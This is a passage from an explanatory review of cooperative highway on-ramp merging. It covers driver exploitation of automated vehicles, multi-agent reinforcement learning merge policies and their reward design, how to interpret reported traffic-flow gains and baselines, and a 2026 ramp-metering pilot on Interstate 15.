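### Drivers who take advantage of a cautious car

Now suppose M is automated and the ramp car has a human driver. If M always gives way, only the first column of the payoff table applies, and the ramp driver always does best by merging. Adam Millard-Ball made this argument about automated vehicles in 2018 and predicted that people would exploit them widely. According to *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020), such predictions still could not be checked on real roads because there were too few automated vehicles.

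In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied nine-second recordings from Waymo robotaxis. They found 706 cases where a human driver cut in ahead of the robotaxi and 3,172 where one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby.

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the car behind | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
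| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers accepted gaps about 2 m shorter in front of the Waymo cars, but they took fewer of the very shortest gaps. If they were aggressively exploiting the cars, they would probably have taken more of those.

Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins ahead of human drivers, and Alhuraish and colleagues see this as a sign of exploitation. But a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that drivers trust the Waymo car to brake smoothly and feel safe with less room. Waymo cars also keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which may have changed which gaps were available.

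Other evidence is mixed. In a 2022 field experiment by Soni and colleagues, which Alhuraish and colleagues summarise, drivers accepted smaller gaps near an automated vehicle and followed it more closely. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a disagreement over earlier field studies, in which some researchers saw drivers merging abruptly ahead of automated cars and others argued that reactions depend on how far people trust the technology. In one study that it cites, only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive. (A later section considers how closely people follow automated trucks.)

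Automated vehicles could respond to exploitation by making it unrewarding. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people bullied a simulated self-driving car out of its right of way. They did so significantly less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. This approach is hard to transfer to a highway. A ramp driver may never meet the same car again, so many cars would have to behave alike for the driver to learn. Refusing to brake for someone who has already moved over is also not an acceptable punishment.

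Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow an extra 2 m of space when a neighbour might cut in, and they ask whether varying the cars' behaviour somewhat would make them harder to exploit. The extra space would make each cut-in safer but also make the gap more attractive to the next driver.

A milder approach is to yield only some of the time, as people do. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) uses a simulator experiment in which 50 New York drivers met three kinds of automated car at an intersection. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated recorded human decisions. An automated M might sensibly hold a steady speed by default, as mainline priority allows, and make room when the ramp car is running out of lane. Some drivers would still take advantage by arriving late on purpose, but they would risk getting stuck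 at the end of the lane.

### When an assertive car misjudges a driver

An automated car that never gives way avoids being exploited but depends on others to brake. An experiment by Scarì and colleagues gives some idea of the risk with real people. Twenty participants, in ten pairs, believed they were always driving against each other, but in half of the trials a well-known interaction-aware planner, which predicts how a person will react to its moves, controlled the other car.

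There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car (about 3 per cent) and 3 in 400 trials between human drivers (about 1 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the automated car is as safe, because a good chance of detecting a difference between 1 and 3 per cent would require about 760 trials of each kind. The researchers had retuned the planner for their simulator, so a better-tuned version might do better.

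How serious a misjudgement is for a ramp car depends mostly on when the car detects it. If the ramp car checks M's expected reaction against M's actual speed while it still has room to stop, a wrong guess delays it by a few seconds. If it has already crossed the line, M's driver has to correct the mistake. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes one second to respond travels 30 m before reacting, which is more than the 25 m left behind a ramp car that moves into the middle of the original 55 m gap. Because both cars are moving at the same speed, that distance shrinks only if the ramp car slows down, so a car that has misjudged a driver and already moved over should keep its speed if the road ahead is clear.

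## Policies learned in simulation

Software can also learn to merge by practising in simulation. In reinforcement learning, a simulated car tries actions, receives a reward or penalty after each one, and gradually improves its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many CAVs learn at the same time, so a mainline car can learn to make room while a ramp car learns to use it. The designer chooses the rewards instead of writing the driving rules, and, as with the payoff tables earlier, the resulting behaviour depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

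### What the cars observe, do and learn

Later work borrows heavily from a design that Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) set out in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*. Each CAV observes the relative positions and speeds of up to five vehicles within 150 m. Five times a second, it chooses to speed up, slow down, hold its speed, or change lanes to the left or right, and an ordinary controller works the throttle and steering. Its reward at each step is

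r = 200 r_c + r_s + 4 r_h + 4 r_m.

- The collision term r_c is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
- The speed term r_s rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s.
- The headway term r_h is ln(d / 1.2v), where *d* is the distance to the car ahead and *v* is the CAV's speed. It is positive if that car is more than 1.2 s away.
- The waiting term r_m is −exp(−(x − L)² / 10L), where *x* is how far a ramp car has travelled along a merging lane of length *L*.

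On a 100 m lane, the waiting term is −0.08 with 50 m left, −0.67 with 20 m left and −1 at the end. Rewards are discounted by 1 per cent per step, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. With these values, standing at the lane end for about 14 seconds reduces a car's total reward as much as an immediate crash.

Training uses two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the total reward still to come. Suppose the critic estimates that a car will earn 10 more points. The car slows down, earns 1 point and reaches a situation where the critic estimates 12 more. With future reward discounted by a factor of 0.99, the outcome is 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 ≈ 2.9 points better than expected, so training makes slowing down more likely in similar situations.

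CAVs usually share one actor and pool their experience to train it. In a common variant, the critic uses information about the whole road during training, but afterwards each car drives with only the actor and its own observations. Developers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm of this type, also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

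### How a reward goes wrong

Suppose a ramp car is running out of lane beside M, a mainline CAV. If M slows to make room, it loses 1 point and the ramp car merges safely. If M holds its speed, the ramp car can either wait and lose 4 points, or squeeze into a short gap with a 4 per cent chance of a crash. In a crash, each car receives the full collision penalty. These numbers are invented. The table shows what the two cars would learn.

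| Collision penalty | Reward each car receives | Ramp car, if M holds speed | M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Its own | Waits (−4 beats −8) | Holds speed (0 beats −1) | M never lets anyone in |
| 10 | Its own | Squeezes in (−0.4 beats −4) | Holds speed (−0.4 beats −1) | One merge in 25 ends in a crash |
| 10 | Average of both | Squeezes in (−0.4 beats −2) | Holds speed (−0.4 beats −0.5) | One merge in 25 ends in a crash |
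| 200 | Average of both | Waits (−2 beats −8) | Makes room (−0.5 beats −2) | Safe merge |

A car on the highway makes room for a ramp car only if its reward penalises the ramp car's wait and heavily penalises a crash. Chen and colleagues gave each connected and automated vehicle (CAV) the average reward of itself and its neighbours. Averaging over every CAV on the road failed in their heaviest traffic, probably because one car's action barely changes that average.

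In medium traffic, the collision rate was 10 per cent with a collision penalty of 10. With a penalty of 100 or more there were no collisions, but the average speed fell from 24.8 m/s at a penalty of 10 to 24.1 m/s at 200 and 23.6 m/s at 10,000. On a mainline with several lanes, the cars changed lanes needlessly until the designers added a penalty for each change.

Policies can become too cautious to merge. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a training run of about seven million episodes in which the merging and mainline cars both ended up braking at 5 m/s² in every situation. Cars that always brake may avoid most collisions, but they don't merge, so a low collision rate means little unless the success rate is also reported.

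### Telling the policy more about the traffic

In *Z-Merge*, the cars' radios reach only 100 m, so a roadside unit sends the CAVs the average speed and density before the merge, in the merge area and on the ramp, along with the queue lengths. Each CAV can change lanes, set its acceleration, or choose a gap of 5 to 20 m. Its reward covers efficiency, safety, comfort, queues, waiting at the lane end and unnecessary lane changes.

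The simulation sent 3,600 vehicles an hour into each mainline lane, twice the flow in the running example, and 900 onto the ramp.

| Penetration rate | Ramp vehicles that merged without stopping or crashing | CAVs that collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 6.3% | 10.7 m/s |
| 20% | 51% | 5.0% | 16.4 m/s |
| 40% | 85% | 4.3% | 21.6 m/s |
| 60% | 93% | 2.7% | 23.3 m/s |

At 60 per cent penetration, a rival method that also combined lane changes with gap control but lacked the zone data got 83 per cent of ramp vehicles onto the mainline. At 5 per cent, it did about as well as Z-Merge. The methods differ in other ways, so the zone data may not explain the whole difference. The safest rival method adjusted only gaps. At 60 per cent penetration, fewer than one in a thousand of its CAVs collided, but traffic averaged 9 m/s and only 59 per cent of ramp vehicles merged.

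Taken literally, Z-Merge's published safety reward penalises a near miss more than a crash. A crash scores −1, while being 6 m from a car in the target lane scores −12/6 = −2. Z-Merge then compresses each score with the tanh function to keep any one term from dominating, which gives −0.76 and −0.96. The larger penalty for near misses may be one reason why collisions remain.

CAVs can also benefit from distinguishing between automated and human-driven neighbours. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*. One part of their network processes data on nearby CAVs, including their latest decisions, and another processes only the past movements of human-driven vehicles. During training, a central critic also learns how interactions across the whole road affect traffic.

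Their reward gives more weight to the CAVs that are doing worst. A car with reward *r* receives a weight proportional to exp(−r/τ). If two cars score −1 and −2, the worse one gets 62 per cent of the weight at τ = 2 and almost all of it at τ = 0.05. Training starts at τ = 2 and gradually lowers it to 0.05. Starting at 0.05 made training unstable, because the cars faced the hardest cases before they had learned basic coordination.

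The policy was trained with 25 vehicles, 40 per cent of them CAVs, on a road where lanes end. It was then tested without retraining on a road with the lane drops in different places. The results were compared with simulated traffic made up entirely of human drivers. Safety-critical events include collisions, emergency braking and getting too close to another vehicle.

| Lanes that end | Vehicles | Penetration rate | Average speed, human → mixed | Safety-critical events, human → mixed |
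|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 30 | 30% | 15.2 → 18.5 m/s | 8% → 0% |
| A quarter | 40 | 20% | 15.0 → 17.2 m/s | 8% → 0% |
| Half | 30 | 30% | 9.3 → 14.4 m/s | 20% → 20% |
| Half | 40 | 20% | 8.4 → 12.7 m/s | 19% → 9% |

Traffic moved faster in all four cases, but it was no safer in the case with 30 vehicles on the road and half the lanes ending. The central critic helped most in dense traffic. Without it, safety-critical events in that case rose to 24 per cent.

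### A policy tested against recorded traffic

In the potential games described earlier, all cars share one score. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) extends this from single decisions to whole journeys. A car's reward may include terms for its own speed and comfort, and terms that are the same for both cars in a pair, such as a penalty for being too close. The shared score adds up every car's own terms and counts each pair's terms once. Training raises this score, which should lead to a Nash equilibrium.

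The proof assumes that the other cars' movements stay the same when one car changes its policy, but the trained policy reacts to neighbouring cars. If the ramp car cuts in more sharply, M may brake and lose comfort points, which lowers the shared score but not the ramp car's own reward. The guarantee therefore doesn't seem to cover the policy that Yan and Liu tested, so the test results matter more.

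| Surrounding traffic | Collisions | Ramp car's average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the same policy | 0 in 500 | 11.0 m/s |
| Cars following a standard car-following model | 0 in 500 | 5.7 m/s |
| Cars at constant speed | 15.4 in 500 | 1.8 m/s |
| Recorded traffic on Interstate 80 | 0 in 100 | 7.1 m/s |

The fraction comes from averaging five training runs in the table. When surrounding cars never reacted, the policy drove very slowly and still crashed in 3 per cent of merges. A policy trained with only the ramp car learning did equally badly in that test, but it collided in 3.6 per cent of merges in recorded traffic, so having the cars learn together probably helped. The human drivers in the recordings had no collisions and drove slightly faster, at 7.9 m/s, but less smoothly and with less space between cars.

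Recorded traffic has realistic speeds and gaps, but the recorded drivers can't close a gap or yield in response to the software. Some gaps may also exist only because a mainline driver made room for the person who originally merged. A test of only 100 merges without a collision can't rule out a true collision rate of almost 3 per cent.

### Searching for plans that slow a few cars

The plans in *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks*, described earlier, briefly slow a few chosen CAVs. A trained MAPPO policy drives the CAVs the rest of the time. The search for good plans works as follows:

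1. It starts with hand-designed and random plans, keeps those that score well, and varies their speeds and timing.
2. A traffic model predicts the next few minutes with and without each plan. It combines standard driving rules with corrections learned from simulated or recorded trajectories, and estimates each human driver's habits from recent movements.
3. Each plan's score is a cautious estimate of the delay it saves, with a deduction if repeated predictions disagree.
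4. The best plans go to SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, which runs each one in 24 traffic scenarios and compares it with MAPPO alone.
5. A plan passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval shows a reduction in total delay and no group loses more than 10 s per vehicle on average. The groups are CAVs, human-driven vehicles, and the vehicles that started in each of the three lanes.
6. The plans kept form a library. On the road, the controller starts the first one whose conditions the traffic meets.

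The traffic model makes the search more efficient. In a separate test, 30 per cent of the model's plans passed, compared with 2.6 per cent of random plans. The final library contained three plans.

The main test used 192 new scenarios with 2,800 vehicles an hour, 60 per cent of them connected and automated. A vehicle accumulates delay whenever it drives below the speed limit. At half the limit, it loses half a second every second, and while waiting to enter the road, it loses the full second.

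| Method | Total delay per scenario | Change from MAPPO | Change for the most-delayed 10% | Largest average loss for any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO alone | 34,746 s | – | – | – |
| Two CAVs hold 20 m/s for two minutes | 30,896 s | −11.1% | −34 s per vehicle | 4.1 s |
| Hand-written plans | 30,977 s | −10.8% | −42 s per vehicle | 7.1 s |
| Searched plans | 29,790 s | −14.3% | −47 s per vehicle | 6.2 s |

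The searched plans beat the hand-written ones by only 3.8 per cent. Holding one CAV in each mainline lane at 20 m/s for two minutes achieved 78 per cent of the saving. Much of the 14.3 per cent saving therefore comes from slowing some traffic early, which the MAPPO policy had evidently not learned to do well. That policy was not compared with ordinary human traffic, so it is also hard to tell how good it was.

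The search found better timing. One of its plans holds a mainline CAV at 18 m/s for the first 120 s and a CAV in the ending lane at 22 m/s from 20 to 200 s. Using more CAVs didn't reliably help. This two-CAV plan beat ten of the twelve four-CAV plans in the same test.

Slowing traffic adds delay before it saves any time. In one scenario, the plans added 201 vehicle-seconds of delay in the first minute, had made up for it by the third, and had saved about 15,000 vehicle-seconds after 15 minutes. But total delay rose in 45 of the 192 scenarios. Vehicles that started in the inner mainline lane had the largest average loss, 6.2 s, even though they didn't need to merge. Individual vehicles could lose more, because the 10 s limit applies only to group averages. The test covered a single road layout, traffic level and penetration rate, and the results don't include collisions.

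### Where learned policies fail

Performance can fall sharply as traffic gets denser. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train CAVs with a reward for actions that help their neighbours, and give the strongest corrections to cars that cause avoidable risk. They compared their policy with seven others, including Chen and colleagues', in traffic with roughly equal numbers of CAVs and human drivers. Success means that every ramp vehicle merged and no vehicle crashed.

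| Method | Success, low → medium → high density | Runs with a crash, low → medium → high density |
|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 88% → 51% → 31% | 2.0% → 2.7% → 4.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 83% → 36% → 18% | 2.3% → 8.0% → 10.7% |
| Model predictive control | 74% → 23% → 19% | 17% → 34% → 45% |

Even with CARGO, 64 per cent of the high-density runs ended without a crash but with at least one ramp vehicle still waiting. The task was very hard because four or five vehicles started on each road within 220 m. Fitting them all into one lane over the same 220 m would leave about 25 m from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, or 1 s at 25 m/s.

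The reward for helping neighbours mattered most here, and without it the success rate fell from 31 to 2 per cent. When Teng and colleagues corrected all connected and automated vehicles equally, instead of focusing on those causing the risk, the average speed dropped from 22 to 14 m/s.

Chen and colleagues reported no collisions in heavy traffic in their own tests, but when Teng and colleagues tested the same method, it led to crashes in more than a tenth of runs. Both teams used a road of the same length with a similar number of vehicles, but starting speeds ranged from 20 to 30 m/s in Teng's tests and from 25 to 27 m/s in Chen's. This difference may partly explain the crashes, which suggests that small changes to a simulation can cause collisions with a method that previously had none.

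Simulated human drivers are another weakness. They mostly follow a car-following formula and a lane-changing rule, with some random variation. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, human drivers on the ramp don't know that their lane is about to end, so they sometimes get stuck there. Liu and colleagues turned on a setting that prevents human drivers from colliding with one another. A policy trained among drivers who always brake in time can learn to rely on them to do so, like the overconfident planners described earlier.

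The safety filters described earlier could prevent some of the resulting crashes, but the policy would still not learn how people behave. Training against simulated drivers based on human merging data would help more, provided they also react realistically to unfamiliar manoeuvres.

Tests of transfer to real traffic have barely begun. Liu and colleagues changed the road and the mix of driving styles but used the same simulator. Yan and Liu used recorded traffic and left tests with real vehicles to future work. Chen and colleagues recommend more realistic simulation, then safety tests before deployment, and regular updates afterward to handle new situations. Each update would change the policy, so developers would have to repeat the safety tests.

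## Judging claims about traffic flow

Most of the improvements in traffic flow that researchers report for cooperative merging come from preventing jams. In busy traffic, one forced entry can start a jam. Suppose a ramp car moves into the middle of the 55 m gap from the running example. M now has 25 m in front of it, but its driver wants 45 m and brakes. The next driver reacts a moment later and often brakes a little harder, and the slowdown passes back from car to car. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* models such slowdowns as moving upstream at 18 km/h, so after ten minutes drivers 3 km before the merge would be braking.

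If more ramp cars force their way in before the road has recovered, a queue forms. Drivers leaving the queue accelerate slowly and keep larger gaps, so fewer vehicles an hour get through than just before the queue formed. Engineers call this loss the capacity drop. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites earlier work that puts it at 3 to 20 per cent for weaving ramps, where an on-ramp and an off-ramp lie close together and entering and leaving vehicles cross paths.

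The size of the drop limits how much a scheme can gain by preventing it. If a queue discharges 3 per cent below capacity, preventing the drop adds about 3 per cent to the flow. Preventing a 20 per cent drop adds 25 per cent. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* assumes a drop of 20 per cent in one simulation and an average of 30 per cent in another. Preventing a 30 per cent drop would add 43 per cent, so some of the simulated benefit may come from a pessimistic assumption about human traffic.

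### One jam, three measures

Throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. Travel time is how long a vehicle takes to cover a stretch of road, and delay is the extra time compared with driving the same stretch when it is empty. The same improvement can look small or large depending on the measure.

Suppose the lane past a merge can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. In the first hour 2,100 arrive, and after that 1,500 arrive each hour. If a jam forms and cuts capacity by 10 per cent, only 1,800 an hour get through. The queue grows to 300 vehicles and takes another hour to clear, for a total delay of 300 vehicle-hours. If a traffic signal holds the excess vehicles back on the ramp instead, the merge keeps flowing at 2,000 an hour. The queue grows to only 100 vehicles and clears in 12 minutes, for a total delay of 60 vehicle-hours. The table assumes the trip takes ten minutes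 on an empty road.

| Measure | Jam at the merge | Queue held on the ramp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput in the busy hour | 1,800 vehicles | 2,000 vehicles | +11% |
| Average travel time over two hours | 15 min | 11 min | −27% |
| Total delay | 300 vehicle-hours | 60 vehicle-hours | −80% |

Delay changes the most because it depends on the small difference between demand and capacity. A large cut in delay can therefore come with only a modest gain in throughput.

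Some papers use less familiar measures. *Optimal Control-Based Eco-Ramp Merging System for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports an improvement in "mobility" of up to 147 per cent and fuel savings of 47 per cent. Mobility here means total distance driven divided by total time, which is average speed. It rose from 28 to 69 mph (12.5 to 31 m/s), which shortens travel time by 60 per cent. The fuel figure is an increase in miles per gallon, from 20.9 to 30.9, which means that cars burn 32 per cent less fuel over the same distance. The speed gain is relative to traffic without any control, while the fuel gain is relative to traffic signals on the ramp.

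### Checking capacity from the headway

A short calculation shows whether a scheme could raise capacity at all. If each vehicle keeps a time gap *T*, has length *L* and travels at speed *v*, the number that can pass in an hour is

q = 3,600 / (T + L/v).

Several of the schemes described earlier require a time gap of 1.8 s. At 26 m/s, a 5 m car takes another 0.19 s to pass, so one vehicle passes every 1.99 s, or about 1,810 an hour.

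The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard US reference, puts the capacity of a lane under ideal conditions at 2,400 cars an hour where free-flowing traffic moves at 70 mph (31 m/s), and 2,250 where it moves at 55 mph (25 m/s). A scheme running at 26 m/s would need a time gap of 1.3 to 1.4 s to match these figures. Even a human-driven lane that loses 20 per cent of its 2,250 capacity to a jam still carries 1,800 cars an hour, about the most that the 1.8 s scheme can carry.

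Such a scheme can still smooth traffic and prevent jams when fewer than 1,810 vehicles an hour arrive, but it can't raise capacity, because that takes shorter headways. Zhao and colleagues required vehicles to stay 2 s apart, front to front, which allows 1,800 an hour. They also put the capacity of their simulated merge area at about 1,800, so their gains must come from avoiding the jam rather than fitting more vehicles through.

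### What the baseline does to the result

Zhao and colleagues simulated an on-ramp to State Route 91 in Corona, California. They compared their cooperative system, in which every vehicle was connected and automated, to uncontrolled merging and to ramp metering, in which a signal on the ramp releases vehicles at a limited rate. For ten minutes, 1,600 vehicles an hour arrived in each mainline lane and 500 on the ramp, then 1,200 and 300 for the next ten minutes.

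| Average speed | All vehicles | Mainline | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 28.0 mph | 25.1 mph | 51.7 mph |
| Ramp metering | 33.0 mph | 41.8 mph | 17.7 mph |
| Cooperative merging | 69.2 mph | 72.7 mph | 59.4 mph |

The overall gain is 147 per cent over no control and 110 per cent over ramp metering. Which vehicles seem to benefit most also depends on the baseline. Compared with no control, mainline speed almost triples while ramp speed rises by only 15 per cent, but compared with ramp metering, ramp vehicles gain the most. In a second scenario, where mainline and ramp flows peaked at different times, the overall gain was 142 per cent over no control but only 64 per cent over metering. Metering is the fairer comparison because Zhao and colleagues set it to admit ramp vehicles at the same rate as their own system.

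The ramp vehicles' average speed of 59 mph also needs explaining, because a queue should have formed. In the first ten minutes, vehicles reached the outer lane at a rate of 2,100 an hour, but it could carry only 1,800, which should have left 50 vehicles waiting. Some mainline vehicles may have moved to inner lanes, or some ramp vehicles may have waited outside the stretch where the simulation counted their time.

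The easiest baseline to beat is one where every ramp car stops and yields. In the running example, a moving ramp car needs 85 m of mainline road, measured from front to front. A car starting from a standstill needs another 225 m to get up to speed, for a total of 310 m, or 10.3 s at 30 m/s. With 1,800 mainline vehicles an hour and the exponential model used earlier, the share of headways that long is

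e^(−0.5 × 10.3) ≈ 0.6%,

or about ten an hour. If 300 ramp cars arrive every hour, the queue never stops growing, and the average delay depends mostly on how long the researchers run the simulation. Almost any scheme that keeps the ramp cars moving would then cut delay by a huge percentage. Kumaravel and colleagues' 89 per cent reduction, described earlier, came from a stop-and-yield baseline. Real drivers mostly merge at speed, and mainline drivers sometimes make room, so this baseline says little about an ordinary highway.

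At the other extreme, researchers can compare a controller with a version that lacks only the new feature. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* does this for the speed-limit controller described earlier. In simulation, vehicles spent a total of 2,090 vehicle-hours on the network without control, 1,490 with an ordinary controller that treats its estimate of the CAV share as exact, and 1,376 with the new one. The new controller cut the total by 34 per cent compared with no control, but allowing for errors in the estimate cut it by only 7.6 per cent compared with the ordinary controller. Similarly, a simple plan that held two CAVs at a steady speed achieved most of the saving from the plans found by search, described earlier.

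Even the 7.6 per cent comes from a single set of traffic conditions. When the researchers repeated the simulation 24 times with random changes in demand and capacity, the average saving over the ordinary controller was 6.4 per cent. The longest ramp queue shrank by 65 per cent in the single run but by only 19 per cent on average. A rough index of emissions, based on speeds and the number of vehicles, fell by 28 per cent in the single run but by less than 6 per cent on average.

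### Reported gains side by side

All the results below come from simulations or calculations. Demand is in vehicles per hour.

| Source | Method and setting | Penetration rate | Demand | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHWA | Platooning, merging and speed control together; traffic simulation | Not given | Not given | Not given | Throughput up to 28% higher overall and 80% higher at a bottleneck; travel time up to 35% shorter |
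| Zhao and colleagues | Optimised order and speeds with limited ramp inflow; simulated California freeway | 100% | 1,600 per mainline lane and 500 on the ramp, then 1,200 and 300 | No control; ramp metering | Average speed 147% higher; 110% higher |
| *HCOMC* | Gap opening and lane changes; simulated two-lane mainline | 30%, 60% and 90% | About 720 in the outer lane and 510 to 1,200 in the inner | First-in-first-out | Fuel use from 1.5% lower to 3.0% higher |
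| *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* | Speed limits for CAVs; flow model of a ring road in Hohhot, China | Varies over time and between road sections | A peak that overloads a lane drop | No control; ordinary controller | Total time 34% lower; 7.6% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | CAVs choose lanes to reduce everyone's delay; calculation for a weaving ramp | 0 to 100% | A few hundred in total | Human drivers only | No gain below about 60% CAVs; best result from about 70% |

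FHWA's figures are the hardest to interpret because it is unclear what traffic the simulations started from. Preventing a 20 per cent capacity drop would increase flow by 25 per cent, so the scheme probably also shortened headways to reach 28 per cent. The 80 per cent increase requires much shorter headways. If a jammed lane discharges 1,800 vehicles an hour, 80 per cent more is 3,240, or one vehicle every 1.11 s. At 26 m/s, that leaves a time gap of 0.92 s. Platoons could plausibly drive this close together, but most vehicles in the lane would have to belong to one. The CARMA track test involved too few vehicles to measure any of these effects.

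The changes in *HCOMC* were small because the outer lane carried only one vehicle every five seconds, so there was no jam to prevent. The simulations also did not measure throughput. The clearest benefit was that traffic settled faster after the merge. When a mainline car changed lanes to make room, traffic settled in 11.8 s, compared with 26.1 s with first-in-first-out. The extra lane change also increased fuel use by 3 per cent in this case.

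Percentage gains are thus a poor way to rank these schemes. The 147 per cent gain was possible only because the baseline was badly jammed, and no scheme could achieve a similar gain in the light traffic that *HCOMC* used.

### How many CAVs it takes

The effect of a few CAVs on capacity depends mostly on how closely they follow human drivers. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* calculates capacity from the average headway. If a share *p* of vehicles are CAVs in random order, this is

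h = (1 − p)² h_HH + p(1 − p)(h_HC + h_CH) + p² h_CC.

Here h_HH is the headway of a human driver behind a human driver, h_HC of a human driver behind a CAV, h_CH of a CAV behind a human driver, and h_CC of a CAV behind a CAV. Dividing 3,600 by *h* gives the capacity.

The table applies the formula to three invented kinds of CAV. Human drivers always keep a headway of 1.5 s.

| Penetration rate | CAVs keep 2.0 s behind everyone | 2.0 s behind human drivers, 1.0 s behind CAVs | 1.5 s behind human drivers, 1.0 s behind CAVs |
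|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,400 per hour | 2,400 per hour | 2,400 per hour |
| 10% | 2,323 | 2,338 | 2,408 |
| 25% | 2,215 | 2,304 | 2,451 |
| 50% | 2,057 | 2,400 | 2,618 |
| 75% | 1,920 | 2,743 | 2,954 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

A low share of CAVs can therefore reduce capacity. In the middle column, CAVs reduce it slightly until they make up half of the traffic, because most of them follow human drivers at a cautious distance. In the right-hand column they never reduce it, but a 10 per cent share adds almost nothing, since only one in a hundred pairs of consecutive vehicles consists of two CAVs. Capacity would start to rise at a lower share if CAVs located each other and formed platoons.

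Assumed headways can be very optimistic. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* assumes 0.3 to 0.45 s between two CAVs, which would leave only 3 to 7 m between the bumpers of 5 m cars travelling at 26 m/s. These headways do not produce absurd results in the paper's ring-road simulation because a separate limit in the model keeps capacity below about 2,350 vehicles an hour per lane.

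Besides increasing capacity, CAVs might improve the choice of lanes, which Wang and colleagues study. At a weaving ramp, a driver passing through in the outer lane can stay there or move to the inner lane to avoid vehicles entering and leaving. Human drivers pick whichever is better for them, so more of them move over than is best for traffic as a whole. CAVs programmed to account for everyone's delay therefore stay in the outer lane.

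CAVs that stay in the outer lane change nothing at first, because each one makes the lane less attractive and a human driver moves over in its place. If 60 per cent of drivers would have stayed anyway, CAVs start to make a difference only when they exceed 60 per cent of these through vehicles, because by then no human drivers remain in the outer lane to displace. In Wang and colleagues' numerical example, delay starts to fall at about 60 per cent and reaches its minimum at about 70 per cent. With several types of driver and CAV, the figures were about 75 and 80 per cent. Traffic in these examples was extremely light, so the thresholds may be quite different on a busy road.

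Wang and colleagues also cite simulations in which a CAV share of only 5 to 10 per cent raised average speeds and suppressed stop-and-go waves. These results don't necessarily conflict with their own. On a single lane, nobody can pass a CAV that slows down gently, so every driver behind it has to slow down too, and one CAV can smooth the traffic for a long line of cars. On several lanes, human drivers can overtake it or move into the space it leaves.

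Traffic models differ greatly in how they treat overtaking. In *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks*, human drivers on a free-flowing road keep their own speed whatever the CAVs do. If 35 per cent of vehicles are CAVs limited to 50 km/h and human drivers want to do 120 km/h, the model gives an average speed of 95.5 km/h. A simulation in which human drivers get stuck behind the CAVs would show a much larger drop in average speed for the same share of CAVs.

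Conclusions about traffic flow also depend on the measure used. In *HCOMC*, reducing the share of CAVs from 90 to 30 per cent slightly increased the amount of slow traffic but lowered total fuel use by 1.8 per cent. Judged by fuel use alone, fewer CAVs would appear to be better.

### Ramp metering and the Interstate 15 pilot

Ramp metering needs no CAVs. Sensors measure the mainline traffic, and the ramp signal releases cars only as fast as the merge can absorb them. Suppose 400 of the 2,100 hourly arrivals in the earlier example come from the ramp. The signal would prevent the jam by admitting 300 an hour, or one every 12 s. Total delay would fall from 300 to 60 vehicle-hours, but ramp drivers would bear all of it. Each would wait nearly eight minutes if ramp arrivals then dropped to 300 an hour.

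Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off. In their first scenario, metering raised mainline speed by 66 per cent and cut ramp speed by 66 per cent. Overall average speed rose by 18 per cent in that scenario and by 47 per cent in the second, with no CAVs. Fuel economy barely changed because the ramp vehicles kept stopping and starting. Cooperative merging could improve fuel economy by slowing ramp cars gently instead of stopping them, which would also leave them more room to accelerate.

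On 1 June 2026, the Riverside County Transportation Commission (RCTC) in California and its partners began a two-year pilot of advanced ramp metering along eight miles of northbound Interstate 15, in Temecula and Murrieta. Coordinated signals at three on-ramps respond to traffic on the freeway and queues on the ramps, and roadside signs recommend speeds to drivers. The pilot has $33 million in funding, according to RCTC's *Commission’s project incorporates smart tech to improve traffic flow along I-15* (2026).

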